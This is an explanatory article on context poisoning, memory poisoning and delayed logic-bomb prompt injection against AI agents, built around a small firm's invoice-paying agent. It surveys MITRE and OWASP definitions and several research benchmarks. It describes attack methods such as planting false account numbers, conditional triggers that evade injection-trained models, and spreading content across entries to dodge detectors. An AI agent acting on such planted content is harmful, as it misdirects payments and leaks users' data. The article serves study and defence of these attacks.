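# Logic bombs and context poisoning in attacks on AI agents

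## How agents use context, retrieval and memory

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system, and reading the results. Many agents also search document collections and keep notes from one task to the next. An outsider who can get text into any of these places may be able to influence what the agent does. Context poisoning means planting false or hostile content in material an agent will later use, and a logic bomb is planted content that does no harm until some condition is met. Both use the agent's normal process of gathering text and acting on it.

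In a harmless example, a small furniture maker runs an office agent that reads suppliers' documents, keeps notes about them and pays their invoices. One Monday in April, the bookkeeper asks it to pay the timber supplier's March invoice.

### What goes into the context

The model at the centre of the agent has no direct access to the firm's files. At each step it receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces more tokens. Developers call this whole input the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which advises people building on the company's Claude models, uses the term in the same way.

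To handle the bookkeeper's request, software around the model assembles the context from five kinds of text. The first is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the agent's purpose, its tools and the need for a manager's approval of payments above a certain sum. The second is the bookkeeper's request. The third is tool results, such as the text of the invoice once the agent has opened the mailbox. The software may also add retrieved documents, here the clause on payment terms from the timber contract, and memory, perhaps a note from February that this supplier wants the order number in the payment reference.

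The agent's context builds up in steps. The model first produces a request to search the mailbox, and the software runs the search and appends the result. The model then reads the longer context and produces its next request. Anthropic's short definition of an agent is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". By the time the office agent reaches the payment, much of its context may be text that nobody at the firm wrote.

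Earlier turns of a conversation also stay in the context, and the model depends on them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. A user asks for a company's quarterly net income, gets an answer, and then asks about "their" operating cash flow. The software sends the model this second question along with the first exchange and two documents from a database. Without the first exchange, the model could not tell which company "their" refers to.

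Every model has a maximum context length, though, and Anthropic reports that accurate recall declines well before a model reaches it. Developers therefore choose what to load. Some systems fetch material the model is likely to need before it starts; others give the model file names and links and let it open what it needs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does both. When a conversation nears the limit, many agents use compaction, in which the model summarises the history and work continues from the summary. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant tool output. After a long day of processing invoices, the office agent might be working from a one-page summary, with the original emails no longer in its context.

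### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching stored text that matches the current request and adding it to the context. The standard method for documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020). RAG has three steps.

1. **Index.** Software cuts the documents into passages, and an encoder model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near one another. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
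2. **Match.** A second encoder turns the request into a vector of the same length, and the system scores each passage against it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. With vectors of only two numbers, a request at (1, 2) scores 8 against a passage at (2, 3) and 3 against a passage at (3, 0), so the first passage ranks higher. The system keeps the few highest scorers; Lewis and colleagues trained with the top five or ten.
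3. **Insert.** The software joins the winning passages to the request and hands the result to the model. In the 2020 system this was plain concatenation.

Matching by vectors is called dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, the older approach, compares the words themselves, so it can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. Many systems combine the results of both, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this hybrid approach improves accuracy across a range of tasks.

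In all these variants, the score measures how closely a passage relates to the request, not whether it is true or who wrote it. If the office agent searches for the timber supplier's payment terms, a current contract and an obsolete draft may score almost the same. In Lewis and colleagues' design, replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without retraining, which they counted as a strength. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the index some influence over the answers.

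### Memory

A document collection of this kind usually has an owner who maintains it, and the agent only reads from it, whereas an agent also writes to its memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes classical RAG, which consults an external source for one task, from memory, which accumulates from the agent's own activity and carries over to later tasks. The paper adds that this distinction is becoming less clear, because some retrieval systems now update themselves as they run and researchers in both fields count the same systems as part of their field.

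Long-term memory comes in several types. This division follows Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the study behind the MPBench benchmark for attacks on memory:

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world. The office agent's might include the timber supplier's account number and the days on which it delivers.
- Experience memory holds records of past actions and how they turned out, for example that a February invoice arrived without an order number and an email to the supplier's accounts desk fixed it.
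- Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, often called skills. The agent's skill for paying an invoice might run: find the matching order, compare the amounts, check the account number, submit the payment.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the terms semantic and episodic memory for what Dash and colleagues call factual and experience memory, and it describes how episodic memories can become semantic ones. For example, a customer-service agent that has handled hundreds of similar complaints might condense them into a rule that goods damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement. The survey calls this step fragile and hard to validate. Once the rule exists, the agent can apply it without rechecking the cases behind it.

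Procedural memory deserves more caution than the other two. An agent may or may not rely on a wrong fact when it reasons, but it carries out a wrong step in a skill each time it uses the skill.

Dash and colleagues define a memory system as *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). The store *S* persists across sessions. The write function *W* takes the current context and produces a change to the store. The retrieval function *R* takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Since *W* works on the whole context, a sentence from a supplier's PDF can in principle reach the store as easily as a sentence from the bookkeeper.

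Products differ in how they implement *R*. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, into which the software loads the user's instruction files and the beginning of the notes that the model wrote for itself in earlier sessions. Anthropic cautions that the model treats both as context rather than as enforced settings, so the agent can break a rule in a memory file.

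Dash and colleagues name four ways an entry can be written, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What settles the content | Harmless office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to store something | The instruction itself | The bookkeeper tells the agent to remember the supplier's new trading name |
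| Standing policy | Incoming content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt | The model's judgement of what fits | The developer's rule is to save useful supplier facts, so the agent notes the delivery days on a price list |
| Summarisation | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | At the end of the day the agent condenses forty invoices into a short record |
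| Experience into skill | Something about the task just finished, such as a new workflow or a corrected error | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | After sorting out a split delivery, the agent saves the steps it took |

When given an explicit instruction, the agent stores what the instruction specifies without exercising judgement, whereas in the other channels the model infers what to keep. An instruction to remember something counts as explicit regardless of its source, whether that is the bookkeeper or a page the agent is reading. A request from the bookkeeper to turn a finished job into a skill is also an explicit instruction, because the request started the write.

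*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines persistent state as whatever an agent carries from one request to the next, including conversation history and reusable skills as well as memory entries. The paper writes the update as *s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*(*t*)), where *s*(*t*) is the state going into interaction *t* and *h*(*t*) is the record of that interaction, consisting of the user's query, the agent's actions and everything the tools returned. What the office agent read on Monday can therefore affect how it handles an unrelated invoice on Thursday.

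### Instructions and data in one sequence

The bookkeeper's request is an instruction. The timber invoice is data, so the agent should read the amount from it but not follow any instructions it contains. People in an office rarely confuse the two, but a language model can, because it receives both in the same sequence of tokens.

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token from the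 text so far and has no internal division between commands and content to enforce. The article concludes that developers may never fully remove the risk and should design systems to limit the damage. NIST likewise traces many weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

Developers wrap each piece of context in tags that give its role, such as system, user, tool result or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of those tags. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model had assigned to a piece of text. The training examples were identical passages in different tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of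 the tags.

They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The style of the text therefore affected the score more than the tags did. These figures are for gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

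Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this weakness. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of a translation prompt that users could override. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile instructions into its input. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions reach the model inside content it reads, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. In David C's example, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's CV-scoring tool follows it. The candidate misleads the recruiter without ever having access to the tool.

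### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal, which varies between studies. Dash and colleagues count a success when the planted instruction ends up in the agent's memory, while Li and colleagues count one only when the agent completes the harmful action. Suppose that in 100 trials an attacker gets an entry into memory 40 times, and 10 of those entries later lead to a harmful act. The success rate is 40% under the first definition and 10% under the second. Dash and colleagues also report the share of successful writes that influence a later session, which would be 25% in this example. Comparing rates between papers therefore means little without knowing what each paper counted.

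Detectors need different measures. Suppose the office agent's memory holds 20 poisoned entries and 980 harmless ones, and a detector flags 18 of the poisoned entries and 49 of the harmless ones.

- The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of poisoned entries that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless entries that it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
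- Precision is the share of flagged entries that really are poisoned: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Nearly three in four alarms are false here for a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, because harmless entries vastly outnumber poisoned ones. On a test set of 500 poisoned and 500 harmless entries, the same detector would flag 450 poisoned entries and 25 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would be about 95%. Researchers often test on sets with a far higher share of poisoned entries than a working agent's memory is likely to contain, so the precision they measure will overstate how far an office could trust each alarm.

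## What context poisoning is

MITRE and OWASP, two organisations that publish catalogues of security threats, define the scope of context poisoning differently. Research papers give narrower definitions.

### The MITRE and OWASP definitions

MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes an attacker who manipulates the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions, which can "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". D3FEND is a database of defences maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The same text appears in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It was one of 14 additions about agents that MITRE made to ATLAS with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents.

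The entry covers two forms of context poisoning. In the memory form, the attacker gets instructions or preferences into the agent's memory, and they carry over to later sessions. In the thread form, covered by MITRE D3FEND's *Thread*, the hostile instructions are in the history of one conversation and affect the rest of it. A thread can run over several sessions and have several participants. MITRE's example is an agent in a Slack channel, where one message from a member can change how the agent later deals with the others.

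ATLAS puts planted documents under a different technique, which MITRE D3FEND lists as *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. An attacker places content where an agent's tools will retrieve it, sometimes with common queries in mind. The content may be false information, hostile instructions or both.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software vulnerabilities, covers all of this in one entry, Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06). The entry is sixth in a list of the main risks to agents, announced on 9 December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's chair, gives OWASP's definition, in which attackers poison "RAG stores, memory, or context windows" to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or set off hidden or risky behaviour in other sessions or other agents.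 The slide has an earlier title, Memory & Context Injection, but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* gives the same definition under the final one.

The first public draft of the entry, OWASP's *ASI06*, describes how false information can enter a document store through a public wiki that a company's software collects from, through unchecked user uploads, or through a break-in to the database itself. It adds that false information from a store can carry more authority than a bare assertion, because the model has a document to back it up.

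| Where the planted content sits | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| An ongoing conversation | Context poisoning, thread form | ASI06 |
| Long-term memory | Context poisoning, memory form | ASI06 |
| A document store the agent searches | A separate technique, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | ASI06 |

A clause from the contract folder and a note from memory both reach the model as text in its context, which is a reason to group them in a single entry, as OWASP does. But other people maintain the folder while the agent writes its own notes, so a defender has to check them at different points, and MITRE's division reflects that.

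Some research papers define the attack more narrowly. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) counts an attack as memory poisoning only if the agent later treats the attacker's entry as authoritative when deciding what to authorise. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar formal definition, in which content enters memory from a source that is not authorised at the time, and the agent later retrieves it and acts as if someone had permission to use a resource when they do not. In the paper's example, a malicious document leads the agent to record that Alice has temporary administrator rights over every database, and the agent then grants her access that nobody approved.

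This works well for access control, but it leaves out a planted note that only makes the agent recommend a worse product, because no permission depends on the note.

*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) uses "context poisoning" in yet another sense. One app connected to ChatGPT leaves content in a store that all the apps in a session share. The model consults it on every later turn, and the effect appears through a different, benign app. The paper compares this to DNS cache poisoning, in which a false internet address stays in a shared lookup table and misdirects everyone who relies on it. It classes the attack as a kind of indirect prompt injection.

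### A working definition

The broad definition given at the start still works best for studying detection. Under that definition, context poisoning is planting false or hostile content in material that an agent will later use as context.

"Planting" means that someone put the content there to influence an agent. Old files and the agent's own mistakes do not count, however much harm they do. "Hostile" content serves the person who planted it against the wishes of the people the agent works for. The definition also includes "false" content because much of the planted content in published studies contains no instructions. The words "hostile" and "false" exclude accurate information that somebody supplies openly and instructions that the agent's own users choose to store.

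The last part of the definition excludes training data. "Later" means any time after the attacker plants the content, so a doctored invoice qualifies while it is still in the mailbox. This makes the working definition looser than the public ones. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, explains that the entry is about attacker-controlled content that the system carries forward and continues to trust. An invoice that the agent reads once and doesn't save would be a marginal case under that description. The looser definition seems more useful because nobody can tell from an invoice whether the agent will save part of it.

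Context poisoning can do much more damage when the agent saves the poisoned content to memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the claim as a user preference and apply it to every invoice afterwards, long after the email has left its context. Context poisoning that targets long-term memory is called memory poisoning.

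The definition leaves open how the content gets in because researchers' assumptions about that have changed. AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, poisoned agents' memories and knowledge bases. Dash and colleagues note that it assumes direct access to the memory, which limits how well its results apply to agents in real use.

MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues presented at the same conference in 2025, needs no such access because the attacker only sends queries to the agent. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the agent carries out a malicious plan and then saves it.

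In some newer studies, the attacker never communicates with the agent. Yang and colleagues append hostile text to a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They tested five open-source memory systems, which store information in forms ranging from extracted facts to linked notes and graphs, and found all five susceptible.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

Planted content can be an instruction or false information. In the furniture maker's office, an attacker might plant an instruction to copy invoices to an outsider, or a false account number for the timber supplier.

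A planted instruction works only if the model treats a piece of data as a command, which is the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, but a planted fact can cause harm without it. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the supplier, the agent looks up the planted account number in its notes and pays it. The agent has followed the right person's instruction and used its notes for their proper purpose, so even a model that never followed commands found in documents would send the money to the wrong account.

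Once the agent has stored the content, a false fact is harder to distinguish from an instruction. The email in Yang and colleagues' example makes a false claim about what the user likes, but in memory it works as a standing instruction. The wording may also change, because many memory systems rewrite what they store. Yang and colleagues therefore use a language model as a judge to label the stored version as an exact copy, a transformed version with the same meaning, or a fragment that keeps only part of the meaning. The judge also records when it finds nothing it can trace to the planted text.

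A made-up record of a past job is similarly ambiguous between a report and an instruction. It describes a task and the steps that supposedly solved it, but an agent that uses its past experience as guidance will repeat those steps.

### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues sort planted content by how easy it is to spot in the raw text. Strong-signal content has features a classifier could detect, such as imperative verbs, references to the agent's memory, words that imply permanence, or a conditional structure. Weak-signal content has none of these features and reads like ordinary information. The agent stores it because it seems to fit the agent's own rule for what to keep.

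Their benchmark covers six classes of attack. The percentages are the share of test cases in which the planted content ended up in memory.

| Planted content | Signal | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to store something | Strong | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| An order that depends on a later reply from the user | Strong | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| One claim repeated across the material the agent reads | Strong | 45.1% | 85.2% |
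| A fabricated fact or policy | Weak | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| A record of a past task that never happened | Weak | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| A task that the agent turns into a harmful skill | Weak | Not applicable | 58.3% |

A "weak" signal gives a detector little to go on, but the attack can still succeed. On HERMES, the average success rate is 68% for the three strong-signal classes and 65% for the three weak-signal classes, and the plain order to store something had the lowest rate of all six. HERMES saves information freely, so content that merely looks useful has a good chance of being saved. OpenClaw saves less, and its averages are 44% and 20%. Dash and colleagues ran both agents only on GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might behave differently.

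Of the fabricated facts that HERMES stored in memory, 42% influenced a follow-up session, compared with 86% of the stored plain orders. Multiplying these rates by the storage rates shows that about 27% of all attempts with fabricated facts and 37% of those with plain orders both reached memory and had an effect. A stored fact affects behaviour only when the agent uses it, which may be why a smaller share of the stored facts influenced the follow-up session.

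Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection detectors without modifying them. Each one caught a smaller share of the weak-signal content than of the strong-signal content, by 18 to 42 percentage points. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, had the highest detection rate overall. It flagged 84% of the strong-signal cases and 42.5% of the weak ones.

The table's split between strong and weak signals doesn't always match the split between instructions and facts. Repeating a claim counts as a strong signal even when the claim is a plain statement, while a harmful skill counts as a weak signal even though the agent carries out its steps. The repetition class is an awkward fit anyway, since each copy might look harmless and the suspicious part is how often it appears.

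*MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, handles that problem by counting entries. Its lowest tier is a single, openly harmful entry, which a check could catch before the agent stores it. In the next tier, the attacker spreads the harmful content over several entries that are each plausible alone, so a detector that reads one entry at a time may find nothing wrong. The top tier adds delayed activation.

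### Poisoned training data

Context poisoning, unlike training-data poisoning, does not change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets those weights, so someone who corrupts the training data can affect everybody who uses the resulting model, and deleting the bad data afterwards does not repair the weights. After context poisoning, the furniture maker could in principle fix its agent by deleting the poisoned note or document and every entry the agent had derived from it, provided that it found them all.

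A rough test for context poisoning is to run the same model on the same request with an empty memory and documents known to be clean. If the bad behaviour disappears, the context was probably the cause. Bad behaviour that persists suggests a problem in the model itself.

OWASP lists context poisoning and data poisoning separately. Sotiropoulos defines data poisoning as the manipulation of data for pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or embedding. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning remains a separate category in OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications. The categories overlap, though. Embedding produces the vectors in a retrieval index, so that part of the definition comes close to covering ASI06's document stores. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the list's prompt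 injection entry now also covers persistence in memory. The same incident can fit more than one OWASP entry, so counts of incidents by category deserve some caution.

Sotiropoulos also points out that risks once found in the fine-tuning pipeline now arise in daily use, because developers increasingly adapt agents to new work by giving them memories instead of fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning usually takes place in a pipeline that the developer controls, while memory changes as the agent works and reads whatever people send it.

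### The agent's own mistakes

Agents also add errors to their notes that nobody planted. OWASP's draft covers these under the same entry as the attacks and calls the problem "cognitive drift", a slow and unintended divergence between the agent's memory and the real world. The causes it lists include memories that blend imprecisely over time, agents that confirm one another's summaries, outdated entries, and summaries with invented details. AAIF's *Agent memory*, from an industry foundation for agent software, warns that a mistaken conclusion can remain after the material it was based on has left the context.

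The draft recommends keeping earlier versions of the memory to restore and limiting how long entries last. Both measures help whether an error comes from drift or from an attack, so there is a reasonable case for treating the two together. A study of detection has to separate them, however, because if researchers count every wrong entry as poison, their results will not show how well a detector finds attacks.

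An agent can write poisoned entries itself, and these look like its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from persistence, in which the original planted entry comes back in a later session. Propagation can happen when the agent acts on a planted instruction and then logs what it did. The new entry still counts as context poisoning because its content comes from something an attacker planted, and deleting only the original would leave it in place.

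### Hard cases

Microsoft has found company web pages that get an assistant to store a note saying the user trusts the company. This is context poisoning, even though the company may well deserve trust and isn't stealing anything. The note is false about the user, who never expressed this preference, and it serves the company's interest without the user's agreement. Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned* reports that Microsoft matched such attempts to the memory form of MITRE's technique. The definitions that require an authorisation decision would exclude this case, which is a good reason not to adopt them here.

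If the company praises itself on its own site and the assistant weighs that praise as a seller's opinion, that is ordinary advertising, not context poisoning. It also isn't poisoning when a user who likes the company asks the assistant to remember it.

An obsolete draft of the timber contract, written in good faith and left in the folder beside the current one through neglect, is not poisoning either. The agent may retrieve it and pay on the wrong terms, and the firm should fix that problem. The same file would be poisoning if someone had put it there to mislead the agent. The definition therefore depends partly on intent, which a detector cannot determine from the file.

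The false supplier record is the hardest of these cases. The office agent's notes give a new but incorrect account number for the timber supplier. A fraudster may have sent a routine-looking notice of changed bank details, which the agent saved. That would be memory poisoning through a planted fact with a weak signal, and both MITRE's memory form and ASI06 would cover it. But the agent may have misread a digit on a genuine invoice, or a clerk at the supplier may have mistyped it, and either would be an honest mistake.

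The note could be identical in all of these situations, and each time the payment would go to the wrong account. Human review may not help much. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry influences an agent's check of a supplier payment. The agent assures a finance worker that the payment meets the firm's policy, and the worker approves it, although it is fraudulent. To find out which kind of error it had, the furniture maker would have to trace the note back to the email or invoice where the agent got the number.

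## What a logic bomb is when the target is an agent

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in a software system to do harm when a specified condition holds. A false account number in the office agent's notes likewise does nothing until somebody asks for a payment.

In October 2003 Yung-Hsun Lin, a Unix administrator at Medco Health Solutions in New Jersey, altered code on a company server so that it would run on his birthday in 2004. It failed to run because Lin had made a programming error. He corrected the error and reset the code for his next birthday, but another administrator found and disabled it a few months before that date. Lin pleaded guilty and received 30 months in federal prison.

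The usual definition of a logic bomb includes secrecy. A trial program that switches off some features after a month has much the same structure as Lin's code, but its publisher tells customers what will happen, so programmers don't normally call it one.

### What carries over from software

An attacker can do something similar to an agent with ordinary text that does no harm until a later event or request (the trigger) meets the condition set in the text. As with Lin's code, a period of normal operation is weak evidence that nothing has been planted.

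A logic bomb aimed at an agent differs from a conventional one in how it executes. A processor comparing the same two dates gets the same result every time. A language model processes a conditional sentence along with everything else in its context and produces a likely continuation, so it may act when the condition is met, fail to act or act too early.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of these happens. They wrote 896 pairs of planted instructions for agents with banking, messaging, travel and office tools. Both instructions in a pair had the same harmful goal and sat in the same document, but one told the agent to act at once and the other made the action depend on something the user would say later. In each test, the agent read the document during a harmless task in the first turn, and the user supplied the trigger in the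 second. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent's harmful tool call went through.

The table below shows the results for the conditional instructions. Some runs misfired in the first turn and acted again in the second, so a run can appear in more than one column.

| Model | Harmful action before the trigger | Harmful action at the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.3% | 33.9% |
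| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Most of the models hardly ever acted before the trigger. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, where fewer than half of the successful attacks stayed fully dormant until then. But even on Grok-4.20 the trigger led to harm in only about a third of cases, and on the Qwen models in about one in fifty. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of trigger. On Grok-4.20 it was 60% for one family of triggers and 2% for another, although a conventional program would have run in every case.

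These seven models are much weaker than the strongest ones now available. In August 2026 the same researchers tested nine commercial agents, mostly running small or fast models, and got rates between 43% and 83%. They made only 30 attempts on each agent, so the margins of error are wide, and the true rate for the agent at 43% could be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

Delaying the harmful action made the attacks succeed more often. Across the seven models, orders to act at once succeeded in 2.4% of cases on average, and conditional orders in 16.5%. Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested a model trained by its developers to ignore instructions in retrieved data. It carried out none of the immediate orders but 11.8% of the conditional ones, always at the trigger. The researchers' explanation is that by the second turn the planted text has become part of the conversation history, which the model gives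 more weight than a fresh tool result.

An agent that ignores a planted note once might still act on it later, when the rest of the context is different, whereas Lin's code would have failed every year until he repaired it. But the note can disappear when the agent summarises a long session, while code stays on a server until someone removes it. Szczepaniak and colleagues ran only two turns per test, so they could not tell how often summaries or changes of topic would stop a planted instruction from working.

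### Other names for it

Most research on agents uses other terms. Li and colleagues call the pattern a sleeper attack, and Szczepaniak and colleagues call their version an explosive prompt, which they trace to Johann Rehberger's 2024 work on "delayed tool invocation" in Google's Gemini. Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* uses "dormant injection". In its preliminary experiments on agents doing financial tasks, planted instructions reliably influenced decisions once their condition held. It gives no figures, and the rates in the table above are a reason to treat "reliably" with caution.

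The names differ in scope. An explosive prompt always contains a stated condition, and it can sit in the history of a single conversation without reaching long-term memory. A sleeper attack has to carry over from one user request to another, but the planted content may be a false statement with no condition. "Sleeper" is also confusing because *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known 2024 paper from Anthropic, used it for models with hidden behaviour trained into their weights. "Logic bomb" avoids that confusion, although it suggests exact execution.

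### The two-stage definition

Li and colleagues give the most precise definition of the pattern. They define an interaction as everything an agent does in response to one user query. As before, *s*(*t*) is the agent's persistent state at the start of interaction *t*, and *h*(*t*) is the record of that interaction. They add a harm indicator *U*, which is 1 if the attacker achieves their specified goal during an interaction and 0 otherwise.

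1. **Planting.** In interaction *t*, a tool returns hostile content, and the update *s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*(*t*)) carries it into persistent state. The attacker's goal has not been achieved yet, so *U*(*h*(*t*)) = 0.
2. **Triggering.** In a later interaction *t*+*k*, the agent answers a new query with the contaminated state, and the goal is achieved: *U*(*h*(*t*+*k*)) = 1.

Here *k* is at least 1. The query that triggers the harm can be benign and unrelated to the query that brought the content in.

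In the furniture maker's office, let *t* be a request on Monday to file a price list. The list includes a false notice of new bank details for the timber supplier, and the agent saves the details as a note. It files the list correctly and no money moves, so *U* is 0. On Thursday, eleven requests later, the bookkeeper asks it to pay the April invoice. The agent looks up the account number in its notes and sends the money to a fraudster. *U* is now 1, and *k* is 11. If the firm checked only what the agent read on Thursday, excluding the agent's own notes, it would find only a genuine invoice.

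The answer depends on which goal *U* measures. Here the goal is to steal the payment. Dash and colleagues instead count a successful write to memory as the goal. Under their definition, *U* would be 1 on Monday, and there would be no second stage to study.

The condition that *U* starts at 0 also excludes some memory poisoning. If the email about forwarding invoices in Yang and colleagues' example made an agent leak an invoice immediately, the attack would not be a logic bomb, because the first interaction would already have done harm. This would be true even if the agent also saved the false preference and leaked more invoices later.

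A more practical problem is that the two equations together describe only attacks that have succeeded. Until Thursday, *U* is 0 for the poisoned price list, as it would be for an honest one. Lin's code was still a logic bomb when it failed on his birthday in 2004, and an agent's memory can hold planted entries that never take effect. Such entries are probably common, because in Li and colleagues' benchmark, agents wrote to memory in 84% of runs with a planted instruction but achieved the attacker's goal in only 32%. It therefore makes sense for someone checking a memory store to apply the term to any content that an attacker planted to cause harm later, whether or not the harm has happened.

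### Explicit and implicit triggers

Some planted content has an explicit trigger, meaning that it states the condition that activates it, such as a date, a phrase or a type of task. If the content states no condition, the trigger is implicit, and harm follows when a request happens to draw on that content. The false account number is implicitly triggered by any request to pay the timber supplier.

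Li and colleagues describe three attack strategies. In two of them, the attacker plants an instruction for a later occasion, and in one of those the agent must first get some missing information from the user. In the third, the attacker corrupts stored information that the agent relies on when it carries out a legitimate request.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the condition as a function *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*). Here *x* is the current input, *e* is the environment, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions, and *m* is memory. The last variable, *h*, is the state of the software around the model, which sets its tools and permissions, and is unrelated to Li and colleagues' *h*(*t*). When *T* is 0, the system draws its next action from a benign distribution, and when *T* is 1, it draws from a malicious one. Because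 these are probability distributions, the formula is consistent with Szczepaniak and colleagues' finding that meeting the condition made harm much more likely but not certain.

Testing for a hidden condition is hard because the condition can depend on any combination of the formula's four inputs, and the possibilities multiply. If it could combine one of 30 topics, one of 20 tools and one of 12 months, there would be 7,200 combinations to test, before considering different wordings. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent with tools and a memory.

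He also points out that the implant and the trigger are separate and may come from different people at different times. A trigger does nothing to a system that lacks the implant. If the firm deletes the email that set off a harmful action, the stored entry remains, and another trigger can activate it.

One can fairly object to calling a false fact a logic bomb, because an account number contains no logic and a programmer would call it corrupted data. Using the term this way would also cover most memory poisoning, which involves some delay because a stored memory can't affect anything until the agent loads it. But Li and colleagues' definition fits the false fact exactly, and either way, everything works for the bookkeeper until an ordinary request does harm.

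It seems best to count implicit triggers as logic bombs but to discuss their detection separately. Dash and colleagues class a stated condition as a strong signal and a false account number as a weak one, so a detector's success with explicit triggers is little evidence of how well it would detect implicit ones.

### Standing orders

Explicit triggers raise the opposite problem, because people give agents conditional instructions all the time, and these have the same form as a logic bomb with an explicit trigger. The bookkeeper might tell the office agent to email the supplier's accounts desk whenever an invoice arrives without an order number. The agent stores the instruction. Weeks later, such an invoice arrives, and the agent sends an email that nobody asked for that day.

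The difference is who gave the order and whether the firm wants the result. In Li and colleagues' terms, *U* stays at 0 throughout because no attacker's goal is achieved. This settles the definition but doesn't help much with detection, because the distinction again depends on intent.

*MemLineage* (2026) proposes a defence that tracks the ancestry of memory entries. In one of its tests, a trusted user stores a standing order to send an email, and a later turn retrieves it. The agent should send the email, so blocking it counts as a false positive. The defence made no such errors in a small set of scripted cases. A cruder defence in the same comparison, which withheld stored memories from the agent, stopped all three memory attacks but also blocked every legitimate email.

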